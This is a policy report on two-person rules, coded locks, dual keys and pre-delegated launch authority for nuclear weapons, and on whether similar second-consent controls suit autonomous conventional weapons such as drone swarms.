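# Two-person and multi-party authorization for conventional AI-enabled forces

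## Two-person rules, locks and the stages of a military attack

States with nuclear weapons use rules and devices to keep anyone from setting one off alone. American technicians may not handle a warhead unless a second qualified person is there to watch, and a missile crew needs a code from outside before it can launch. Few conventional weapons have comparable safeguards. A pilot or gun crew fires under standing orders, usually with no further approval for the shot itself. Weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves raise the question of whether some conventional forces now need a similar safeguard. This report uses the term "second consent" for any further approval, by a person or a machine, without which an action cannot go ahead.

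The United States is reorganizing around such weapons. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the military (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). In October the command was still a concept, with a target date of October 1, 2027 (The National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). In December, officials were still setting deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). By July, the White House had also told the Pentagon to review its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days (Just Security, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). No revised text seems to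 have come out by early December, so the official definitions are still those in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

In practically every nuclear-armed state, a single head of state can order the use of nuclear weapons (Wellerstein 2020). An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, centers on the difference between the authority to use a weapon and the physical ability to use it. Leaders hold the authority, while crews and custodians hold the ability. The two-person rule divides only the ability, so one person can decide to use nuclear weapons but no one person can carry out that decision. A rule copied literally onto autonomous weapons would have the same limit, because it would stop a rogue operator but do nothing about a commander who gives a bad order.

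### Positive and negative control

Positive control is assurance that a weapon will work when someone with proper authority orders its use, and negative control is assurance that nobody can use it without such an order. Insiders call the pair the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The chapter itself uses "positive control" more broadly, to cover both assurances. The two can conflict, because any lock or extra approval that could stop a wrongful launch could also delay a legitimate one. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this a dilemma. Deterrence seems to rest on being able to launch even under surprise attack, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) explains, and each nuclear state has struck its own balance between that ability and preventing accidental or unauthorized launches.

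For nuclear weapons, the "never" requirement has numerical limits. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million for each credible accident. Directive 3000.09 deliberately sets a much weaker standard with no such figure. It calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and it expressly rules out minimizing risk by never engaging targets.

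Three arrangements do most of the nuclear work:

- The two-person rule requires at least two cleared people whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Both must know the task, and each must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorized act by the other.
- A dual key requires two separate parties, often two governments, to act before a weapon can fire. Missile crews have worked on the same principle. The Titan II missile would not launch unless two people turned keys at once, and the switches stood too far apart for one person to reach both, according to Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*.
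- A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code.

To stop an improper action under the two-person rule, the second person has to notice that something is wrong and object, whereas a key holder only has to withhold the key. A coded lock lets the second party be a thousand miles away, provided that a message can get through.

### Where consent can enter an attack

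Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to striking it a "kill chain". Officials make decisions about a weapon long before the kill chain begins. Any of these decisions can require consent, so each is an authorization point.

1. **Development.** Senior officials approve the design of a weapon before engineers begin formal work on it.
2. **Fielding.** Senior officials approve the finished weapon for operational use, as opposed to tests and exercises.
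3. **Activation.** A commander or operator launches the weapon or switches it on, in a particular place and for a particular time.
4. **Target selection.** Someone, or something, identifies the individual target or the specific group of targets to attack.
5. **Firing.** The weapon releases its munition at that target.
6. **Abort.** A person calls off an attack already under way.

Directive 3000.09 requires extra approvals at the first two stages. At those stages, officials have weeks or months to decide, but they are approving a whole type of weapon and know nothing about the particular convoy or aircraft it will meet. Consent at the firing stage concerns that particular target, but may have to be given within seconds. At the abort stage, unlike the others, the attack continues if no one acts. An abort button is therefore a weaker control than a firing approval, even when the same person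 holds both.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

The Pentagon's two main categories, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, differ in the order of activation and target selection. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, explains the difference in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A person chooses the target of a semi-autonomous weapon before activating it, while an autonomous weapon chooses its own target after a person activates it.

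Under the directive, an operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as every tank of a certain model. Some weapons that look rather autonomous therefore count as semi-autonomous, because a person picked the group. One is the CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small submunitions over a target group, and each one selects its own armored vehicle using laser and infrared sensors.

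Public debate uses different terms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised autonomous ones, and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. These matches are only approximate, because a homing missile that locks onto its target after launch can be semi-autonomous even though nobody approves its final choice. The directive doesn't require either kind of loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

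The boundary between human and machine decisions also shifts during use. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers searching for them individually. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators selected targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

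A second consent given at the target-selection stage needs to lapse after a set time or outside a set area. If only an operating procedure requires human approval, a change to that procedure can remove the requirement without any change to the weapon.

### What can go wrong

A second consent bears very unevenly on the failures that people hope it will prevent.

The two-person rule works best against unauthorized use, because someone who has access to a weapon but no order needs the help of the colleague whose job is to stop him. It works less well against theft, because a thief can bring an accomplice. Once the weapon is gone, the rule offers little protection, but a lock still works if the code is kept elsewhere. Some US nuclear weapons also have a system that wrecks critical components when it detects tampering. A drone that an enemy captures intact raises the same problem, with far lower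 stakes for each weapon but far more often.

Protection against accidents comes from engineering, and consent contributes very little. A fire or a lightning strike involves no decision that a second person could refuse, and US nuclear safety requirements must be met with or without human intervention.

In cases of mistaken identity, the operator has proper authority and sincerely believes that the target is hostile. CNAS attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentified targets, with human operators making most of the errors. It also names misidentification as a leading cause of fratricide (attacks on one's own or allied forces). Locks would not stop these attacks, because the people holding the codes would willingly enter them. A second approver helps only if they notice something that the first one missed.

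An ordinary two-person rule makes it more likely that a weapon fires only when the right authority orders it, but this does not help if that authority gives an unlawful order. To stop such an order, the second party needs a recognized right to refuse, which few armed forces would grant lightly.

The last failure is a machine acting outside its orders. The directive's listed causes include coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks and unanticipated situations. Approval at the fielding stage can make this behavior rarer, but only required consent at target selection or firing, or a working abort, can stop it as it happens.

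### The arithmetic of joint consent

Requiring a second approver can prevent more attacks that should not happen, but it can also block more valid ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each approver wrongly consents to 5% of attacks that should not happen and wrongly refuses 5% of valid ones. If both must agree and their errors are independent, they would wrongly approve 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the attacks that should not happen, one-twentieth of the rate for a single approver. They would also block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of valid attacks, nearly double the rate for a single approver.

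The approvers' independence is fragile because two officers who look at the same radar track or software recommendation can make the same mistake. Suppose that a false picture fools every approver in 4% of the cases that deserve refusal, and that in the rest they err independently as before. The probability that they all wrongly consent is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0025 = 4.24%.

| Invented example | One approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
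|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks approved, independent errors | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Wrongful attacks approved, with a shared false picture in 4% of cases | 8.8% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Valid attacks blocked | 5% | 9.75% | 14.3% |

With the shared false picture, the second approver removes only about half of the wrongful attacks, and the third removes almost none while blocking still more valid ones. Past a certain point, effort is better spent on a second source of evidence than on another signature. Designers of nuclear weapons already work this way. A modern US warhead typically has two independent safety switches, called stronglinks, so that a flaw in one leaves the other intact. One opens on a signal that a person must enter and that the weapon cannot store. The other commonly opens when sensors detect that the weapon is following its expected flight path.

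The value of a second approver also depends on how many of the proposed attacks are valid. If 950 of 1,000 proposed attacks are valid (again, invented figures) and the approvers' errors are independent, adding the second approver stops about 2.4 more wrongful attacks and blocks about 45 more valid ones. That trade-off is easy to accept for a nuclear launch, but it might be a terrible one for a ship under missile attack, where a blocked shot may mean the ship is hit. Much also depends on whether a crew has time to ask again after a mistaken refusal.

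### Why conventional war is different

Nuclear weapons are few, and no state has used one in war since 1945, so a state can apply an elaborate procedure to each. Conventional weapons are used constantly. The Straits Times reports an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine. Requiring a second person for every drone strike would take a great many more people.

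Often there is even less time. CNAS gives the example of the CBU-105, whose 40 submunitions attack within seconds of their release, so keeping a person in the loop for each would take 40 operators, all deciding almost at once. It also warns that requiring live supervision in every case could push commanders back to unguided weapons, which kill more bystanders. This is a good argument against requiring consent at every step, but a much weaker one against requiring a second person's consent before the aircraft drops the dispenser, when there may still be time.

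A code or approval sent from elsewhere also depends on a communication link, which an enemy can jam. The Congressional Research Service says a main reason for wanting lethal autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communications are degraded or denied. So a remote second consent is likely to fail where autonomy is most useful.

### Four questions for any second consent

Anyone designing a system that requires a second consent, from a submarine's launch code to the approval of a drone strike, has to answer four questions. Is consent required for a type of weapon, a mission or a single shot? Who consents, and how independent are that party's evidence and chain of command? How long does consent take compared with the engagement window, which is the time between detecting a target and the last moment when firing is still useful? What happens if no answer comes?

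Designers can choose what happens when no human responds. If a weapon needs approval to fire, the attack does not proceed, which favors negative control, but if a supervisor can only abort, the attack goes ahead. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that cannot finish an engagement as its operators intended must stop or ask for more input. Asking works only if an operator can receive the request. In the case of LOCAAS, a small American loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, the Pentagon worried that longer or wider searches could lead to unintended attacks. A data link would have let the weapon ask for input, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. CNAS reports that the weapon never entered service.

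An unanswered request can also be escalated. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed the approval of counter-drone systems for use. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that if an approving office does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. That figure may have changed, since Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a November revision of what appears to be the same memo. Such a rule suits the fielding stage, where a month's delay is tolerable. A gunner facing an incoming drone has no time to escalate, so someone has to decide beforehand what happens if an approver does not answer.

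## Locks and two-person rules on nuclear weapons

The United States keeps its Minuteman III missiles in underground silos, and their crews do not launch without an order. Normally only the president can give that order, although presidents have at times given commanders advance authority to fire. Even after an order, a launch requires several people and devices.

### From the order to the launch

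1. The president proves his identity with codes on a small card that he carries. They do not unlock any weapon, according to the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. A coded authentication travels with the order, so that officers down the chain can check that it is genuine.
2. The order reaches the missile crew as a short message that includes an unlock code. Entering the code makes the missile ready to accept a launch command. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force, compares this step to cocking a pistol. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes.
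3. The crew's two officers send the launch command, which counts as a vote. One control center's vote is not enough. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that the command must come from two separate centers, as the history blog Commonplace Facts (2020) reports.

In *Guarding the Guardians*, Peter Feaver distinguishes the message that authorizes a launch from the code that makes it possible. A crew acting on its own would lack both, and would also need the help of another crew in a different bunker.

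The two-person rule covers codes as well as weapons. Some early combination locks had four digits so that two people could each know half the combination. But the rule depends on both people paying attention, and they often haven't. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, writes that crews slept on duty and the Air Force knowingly ignored it. At Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, crew members fell asleep while responsible for a container of missile codes. The codes stayed locked up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

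### Allied aircraft and the congressional visit

In 1960 American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons in peacetime. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, had originally held them, but the Pentagon took them over in stages during the 1950s (Defense Department history, published by the Nautilus Institute, 2015). According to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (Belk, 1961), presidential transfers for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left the commission with less than 10% of the stockpile. Meanwhile, American bombs were being loaded onto the aircraft of NATO allies, with American guards beside them.

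Late in 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Bellovin's longer study of the locks, on Columbia University's website, quotes an account of what they found on one runway. A German (or Turkish) aircraft stood ready to take off with live nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked what he would do if the pilot tried to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. According to the account, the exact details are hazy.

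Official records from the time give a similar account. In February 1961 the subcommittee's chairman, Chet Holifield, sent President Kennedy its report, with a letter warning of unauthorized use under a "fictional" custody system (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961)). Six days later Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described one allied base to other officials. One American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room, and one American serviceman stood inside the fence with two armed aircraft that could take off within five minutes. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, Wiesner said the allies could simply have left with the weapons. He also concluded that the US military had been operating illegally.

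Kennedy stopped sending warheads to allied forces until plans for coded locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, worked with Los Alamos on a coded switch that would sit deep inside the warhead. By 1964, scientists at the Livermore laboratory had shown that a weapon could be made to stop working if anyone tampered with its lock. They had chosen this approach over trying to build an indestructible lock.

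### Kennedy's order of June 1962

On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held it. Attached to the order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), was a paper in which Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a single "psychotic" individual
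- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control
- keeping American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or in combat
- making sure that a weapon would not work for an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably stop a lone individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. Full protection against seizure would require a self-destruct mechanism, not yet developed, that triggered if someone tried to bypass the lock. He left the legal question out of his review.

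The weapons would not work without a numerical code from higher headquarters, but Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, which would return the weapon to its 1962 readiness and level of control. A coded lock therefore gives no more control than the rules about who holds the code.

The United States sent nuclear warheads to allied forces before the warheads had locks. On May 1, 1962, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that about 1,000 more were going to allied forces, for a total of roughly 1,580 by July. The locks would come later, starting with the Jupiter missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). Planners expected to finish the whole program in August 1964,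 and in March 1963 the government gave it the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). Yet in 1974, during a confrontation between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no locks and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. Full deployment of the locks took two more years.

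The military caused part of the delay by resisting the locks from the start. Officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. According to Bellovin, they came around because the locks gave commanders more freedom in where they put weapons. Locked weapons could go much closer to the front, because Soviet troops who captured them could not use them.

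### What a permissive action link does

A permissive action link (PAL) interrupts the circuits that arm a weapon. Early models accepted a single four-digit code. Later ones take six or twelve digits and respond to several codes, so one transmission can unlock a whole group of weapons. Other codes are used for training or to disable the weapon. After too many wrong entries or an attempt to bypass the lock, the weapon is inoperative until a factory rebuilds it.

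A 1987 book by Peter Stein and Feaver reported the view that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off a nuclear weapon fitted with a code lock without the code. Outsiders cannot check this because the designs are secret. Bellovin admits that he still knows nothing definite about how the locks work.

Bellovin's Columbia University study calls PALs a security system, because they have to defeat an intelligent opponent, and calls the switches that prevent accidental detonation safety mechanisms. A PAL code is useless unless it stays secret. The signal that opens a safety switch is usually unclassified, because it only has to be a pattern that a fire or a crash is very unlikely to produce by chance.

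In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina, and as one of its bombs fell free, lanyards pulled safety devices into the armed position, although nobody had tried to arm the bomb. The officials who met that February discussed this accident alongside the loose custody of weapons in Europe, but better switches would not have solved the problem of the pilot on the runway.

Aircraft and missiles can have coded locks of their own, separate from the PAL in the warhead. When B-1 bombers were on nuclear alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs before takeoff, but the bomber's crew could not release the weapons until they received another code. A thief who removed a warhead from its missile would leave the missile's lock behind and face only the PAL, if the warhead had one.

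### Thor and the two governments

Britain received 60 American-made Thor missiles starting in August 1958. Twenty Royal Air Force (RAF) squadrons operated them while Americans looked after the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base. A minister told Parliament that the British government owned and manned the system (Hansard 1983). Until the missiles left service in 1963, both countries had to act to launch one, because RAF crews could not fire an American warhead alone and the Americans had no missile crews of their own at the sites.

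The two-key arrangement probably added little delay. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Thor, which was stored on its side without fuel, needed 15 to 20 minutes' notice to be fueled and fired. An American officer already at the site could turn a key well within that time. Twigg and Scott (2000) found that the missiles were at a high state of readiness during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the second key did not prevent preparations to fire.

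The weak point was custody of the keys, because two keys give little protection if one person can reach both. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official, told the February 1961 meeting that a congressman had found the American "key" hanging on a control-room wall, but he did not name the site. Members of the Joint Committee also criticized the two-key control of Thor, although Wiesner thought that the Thor sites seemed to be following the law.

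A dual key also gives the host government a veto, which Washington did not always want to grant. Over the following decades it secretly promised several allies that it would consult them before using nuclear weapons, but kept the wording loose to preserve its "freedom of action", according to documents from the National Security Archive. Unlike a dual key, a promise to consult cannot stop a US president from using the weapons without the ally's agreement. Stronger controls were technically possible, as officials at the 1961 meeting agreed that it would be perfectly feasible to require separate signals from NATO's commander, the United States and the host country.

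### Submarines, British bombs and the eight zeros

The US Navy kept permissive action links (PALs) off its submarine missiles. A submarine at sea faces little risk of capture and has no foreign custodians on board, and messages may not reach it reliably. Launching instead relied on a procedure that involved several keys and most of the crew. The Navy had added a coded control to the submarine force by 1997, according to Bellovin.

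British nuclear bombs had no coded locks, according to a BBC program that the World Socialist Web Site summarized (WSWS 2007). Until the RAF retired the last one in 1998, crews armed them by turning a bicycle-lock key, and the bombs had no other security. The program also reported that British submarines could launch without any central government control, as a deliberate policy.

The best-known dispute is about Minuteman missiles. Blair claims that until 1977 their unlock code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. In a 2004 essay he said the Air Force chose that code because it worried more about delays to a proper launch than about an improper one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that, after the House Armed Services Committee asked for an explanation, the Air Force denied that a code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman.

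Blair cites a 1973 Air Force manual that has the code switches set to zeros "under normal conditions". This proves little alone, because crews might have had to enter a different number in wartime. But he says the launch checklist from that period had no step for entering a number, while the one from March 1978 did. He also quotes the 1977 official history of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command that then ran the missiles, which describes removing the enabling code from the control centers. The Air Force's reply to Congress described codes that are not stored in the control centers, which fits the equipment after 1977 but doesn't settle what came before.

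The two sides may partly disagree about whether a default setting counts as a code. Blair seems to be right on the more important point, that crews in the control center once had everything they needed to launch.

Bellovin's *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) raises a different objection, that the zeros were on a lock for the missile, whereas a PAL is part of the warhead. Bellovin adds that PALs were a response to concerns about capture and about allies, not about American launch officers. Kennedy's order covered only weapons in NATO commands, and in August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether to lock Minuteman at all (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). If Blair is right about the zeros, the Air Force may have gone against the spirit of Kennedy's order, as he argues, but not its terms.

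The 1977 change came out of an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts for those who remained, so it let one officer sleep while the other stayed on watch. That weakened the two-person rule, and a remote lock that needed a code from outside partly replaced the second officer on watch.

### What the controls stop

The locks replaced some desperate arrangements for stopping an ally from launching nuclear weapons on its own. When the Cuban missile crisis began, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have PALs. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's explicit permission. With PALs, the commander would only have had to withhold the code.

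It is harder to judge how well these controls guard against theft and rogue crews, because no thief or crew is known to have defeated them. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't show which safeguard is responsible. Blair mentions a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Most of those he describes were equipment failures and lapses in procedure, though some were deliberate violations of safety rules.

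The controls also weaken as the codes spread, but keeping the codes in a few places lets an enemy destroy them. According to War on the Rocks, the controls focus on preventing use before the president has authorized any, and the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike.

Locks and two-person rules do not stop a bad order from the president. Jacobson (2018) wrote in *Q&A* that, as of January 2018, no member of the Cabinet could curb a president's authority to order a strike. If a president acts on a false alarm, the order will still carry valid codes. The risk is greater under a policy of launching on warning, before enemy warheads land. Blair (2014) calls this policy accident-prone.

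The same limit applies to senior commanders who control the forces directly. A general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command in the early 1960s, later said he had worried about Power's stability and the fact that he could launch the force. An outside code would have helped against Power only if someone else had held it.

### Why the controls were workable

The locks take a lot of work even though there are so few nuclear weapons. Changing Minuteman codes requires sending a team and extra guards to each silo for up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Locking the weapons in Europe took 14 years, though they numbered in the thousands at most.

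Crews never had to fire the weapons in combat, so each extra step used up training time and money but lost no battles. Members of the Joint Committee warned in a 1961 study, however, that in a real fight NATO troops with nuclear weapons might lose border positions while they waited for permission to use them, according to a State Department summary in the National Security Archive.

Guarded sites mattered because the locks were never meant to work alone. A US government paper on the website The President and the Bomb describes PALs as a supplement to administrative controls. Fences and guards give officials time to notice a theft, and the lock then has to hold until they recover the weapon.

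Communication links can be slow or fail without enemy jamming. Wiesner mentioned a four-hour delay at one European site in 1961. Even the Minuteman force, with its buried control centers, lost contact with 50 missiles at a Wyoming base in 2010, a failure that one former missile officer blamed on a single circuit board (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*).

States accept these controls, and some risk that a proper order will fail, because a single mistake could kill millions of people. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, has claimed that President Clinton's authorization codes went missing for months, which would have made a retaliatory strike impossible. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a specialist blog, notes that a former White House aide told a similar story but finds reasons to doubt the aide.

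The Davy Crockett, a small missile for use near the front line, was the nuclear weapon most like a conventional weapon. Wiesner's 1962 plan had no lock for it. He called it a particularly difficult problem because it was small and might be deployed far forward.

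## Pre-delegated authority to fire nuclear weapons

A launch code held at a distant headquarters can stop a rogue missile crew from firing, but nobody can send the code if an enemy strike has destroyed the headquarters. From the 1950s, American presidents dealt with this problem by pre-delegation, giving subordinates advance authority to act under stated conditions without further approval. Historians had evidence of the practice by the early 1980s. The instructions stayed secret until 1998, when the National Security Archive began winning the release of many of them, and parts are still classified.

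### Why air defense came first

In late 1956 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Officials expected some air or sea attacks to leave no time to consult him about defensive measures.

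The targets also made the decision easier. The defenders would be firing at military aircraft some distance from civilian populations, and Eisenhower considered advance authority for such targets "a very much less serious matter". A mistaken shot might have brought down an American or allied plane, but it would not have hit the Soviet Union. Even so, the air defense weapons covered by this first exception made up as much as one-fifth of the US nuclear arsenal in 1961, according to the National Security Archive (2010).

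### What Eisenhower's instructions allowed

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines for other emergencies, and officials spent more than two years turning them into orders. An early draft, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

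Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, shows that Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the drafts of these instructions. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a rapid response might require more delegation. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak, after which allies might demand limits on nuclear use or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by restricting the instructions to six or seven top commanders, each of whom would certify that he had shown them to no one. That December he added that these commanders could not pass the authority down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without the president's specific approval.

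The finished instructions went to the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a commander could act alone only when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. His authority ended as soon as he could reach the president or a successor, and he had to ensure he did not assume it "through accident or misinformation". *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required that commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Bombers could therefore be stopped after takeoff, but missiles could not be recalled after launch.

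In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarized the arrangements for President Johnson. They were essentially Eisenhower's, and the National Security Archive describes them as follows.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do | Duty to consult the president |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers in the upper atmosphere, or submarines on the high seas, threaten the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them | None |
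| Soviet forces attack US forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not against Soviet territory | Make every effort consistent with preserving his command |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | The head of Strategic Air Command could order a strike on Soviet territory | Make every effort consistent with preserving his command |

The instructions were looser about what counted as an attack. They referred to a "major assault" in an area that major US forces occupied. This wording was meant to rule out a nuclear response to a border skirmish, but someone under attack would have had to judge what was major. Burr points out that the instructions made no clear distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc troops had overrun American units in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have used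 nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it, since American and NATO plans already assumed early nuclear use.

### How Kennedy and Johnson handled the orders

In January 1961 Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that under these orders a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you". But Kennedy left the orders in place, so they applied throughout the Berlin and Cuban crises.

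In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest" and that only the president should decide. In March 1964 he nevertheless recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the policy, and Johnson did. The National Security Archive does not explain why McNamara changed course. During that year's election campaign Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed, and he did not correct the record after Bundy advised him to make a statement.

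Even senior officials could be vague about who held power. By March 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. Notes from a White House briefing that month describe the power to decide passing from the president to the vice president and then to McNamara. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, points out that there was no vice president in 1964 and that the speaker of the House was next in line by law.

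Four years later Johnson's advisers asked him to change Furtherance. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. The new orders allowed commanders to respond against one country, make a limited response to a small or accidental attack, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson that the old arrangement "was dangerous". The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day, October 15, 1968.

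Eisenhower's instructions to Strategic Air Command had allowed retaliation only against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". It isn't clear why the later Furtherance orders called for attacking two countries. The most likely explanation is that the first unified nuclear war plan, completed in 1960, treated the whole communist bloc as one target. A later version of the plan let the president spare particular countries, but the Furtherance orders, which applied in his absence, apparently had no matching provision.

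Papers sent to the commanders in November 1968 also specified which subordinates would inherit the authority if the commanders were unavailable, and included a reminder that the 1956 air defense authority still applied. Blair's studies indicate that pre-delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. He has also said that President Clinton cut it back around 1993, though unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* said in 1998 that some elements survived.

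### The submarine B-59

Soviet leaders gave some authority to fire nuclear weapons to commanders at sea. In October 1962 they sent four diesel submarines toward Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the submarine's hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The warhead was about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the American crews hunting the submarines did not know they carried nuclear torpedoes.

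On October 27, American ships trapped one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to signal that it should surface. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow. Peace News, a pacifist newspaper, reports that the explanation reached B-59, but the Soviet commanders later said they never received it. The submarine's batteries were almost flat, the temperature inside was at least 45°C, and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow.

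The account of what happened next rests on testimony given decades later. Orlov, who headed B-59's radio-intercept team, recalls in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* that Savitsky shouted that war might already have started and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. According to Orlov, Savitsky then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, and decided to surface.

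Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the critical moment came later, after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, American aircraft shone searchlights on the submarine and fired near it. Savitsky thought he was under attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the torpedo prepared. He could not get below quickly because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking, and called him back. Ketov said the order never reached the torpedo officer, whereas Orlov said Savitsky summoned that officer in person.

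Both men may be right. The historian Serhii Plokhy, whose work Peace News summarizes, drew on two more of B-59's officers, who recalled one order to prepare the torpedo while the submarine was submerged and another after it surfaced. But according to the National Security Archive, neither those officers nor Orlov and Ketov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but his only known public account, in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, never mentions a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one. A report that the commanders drafted in December 1962 also leaves out the incident.

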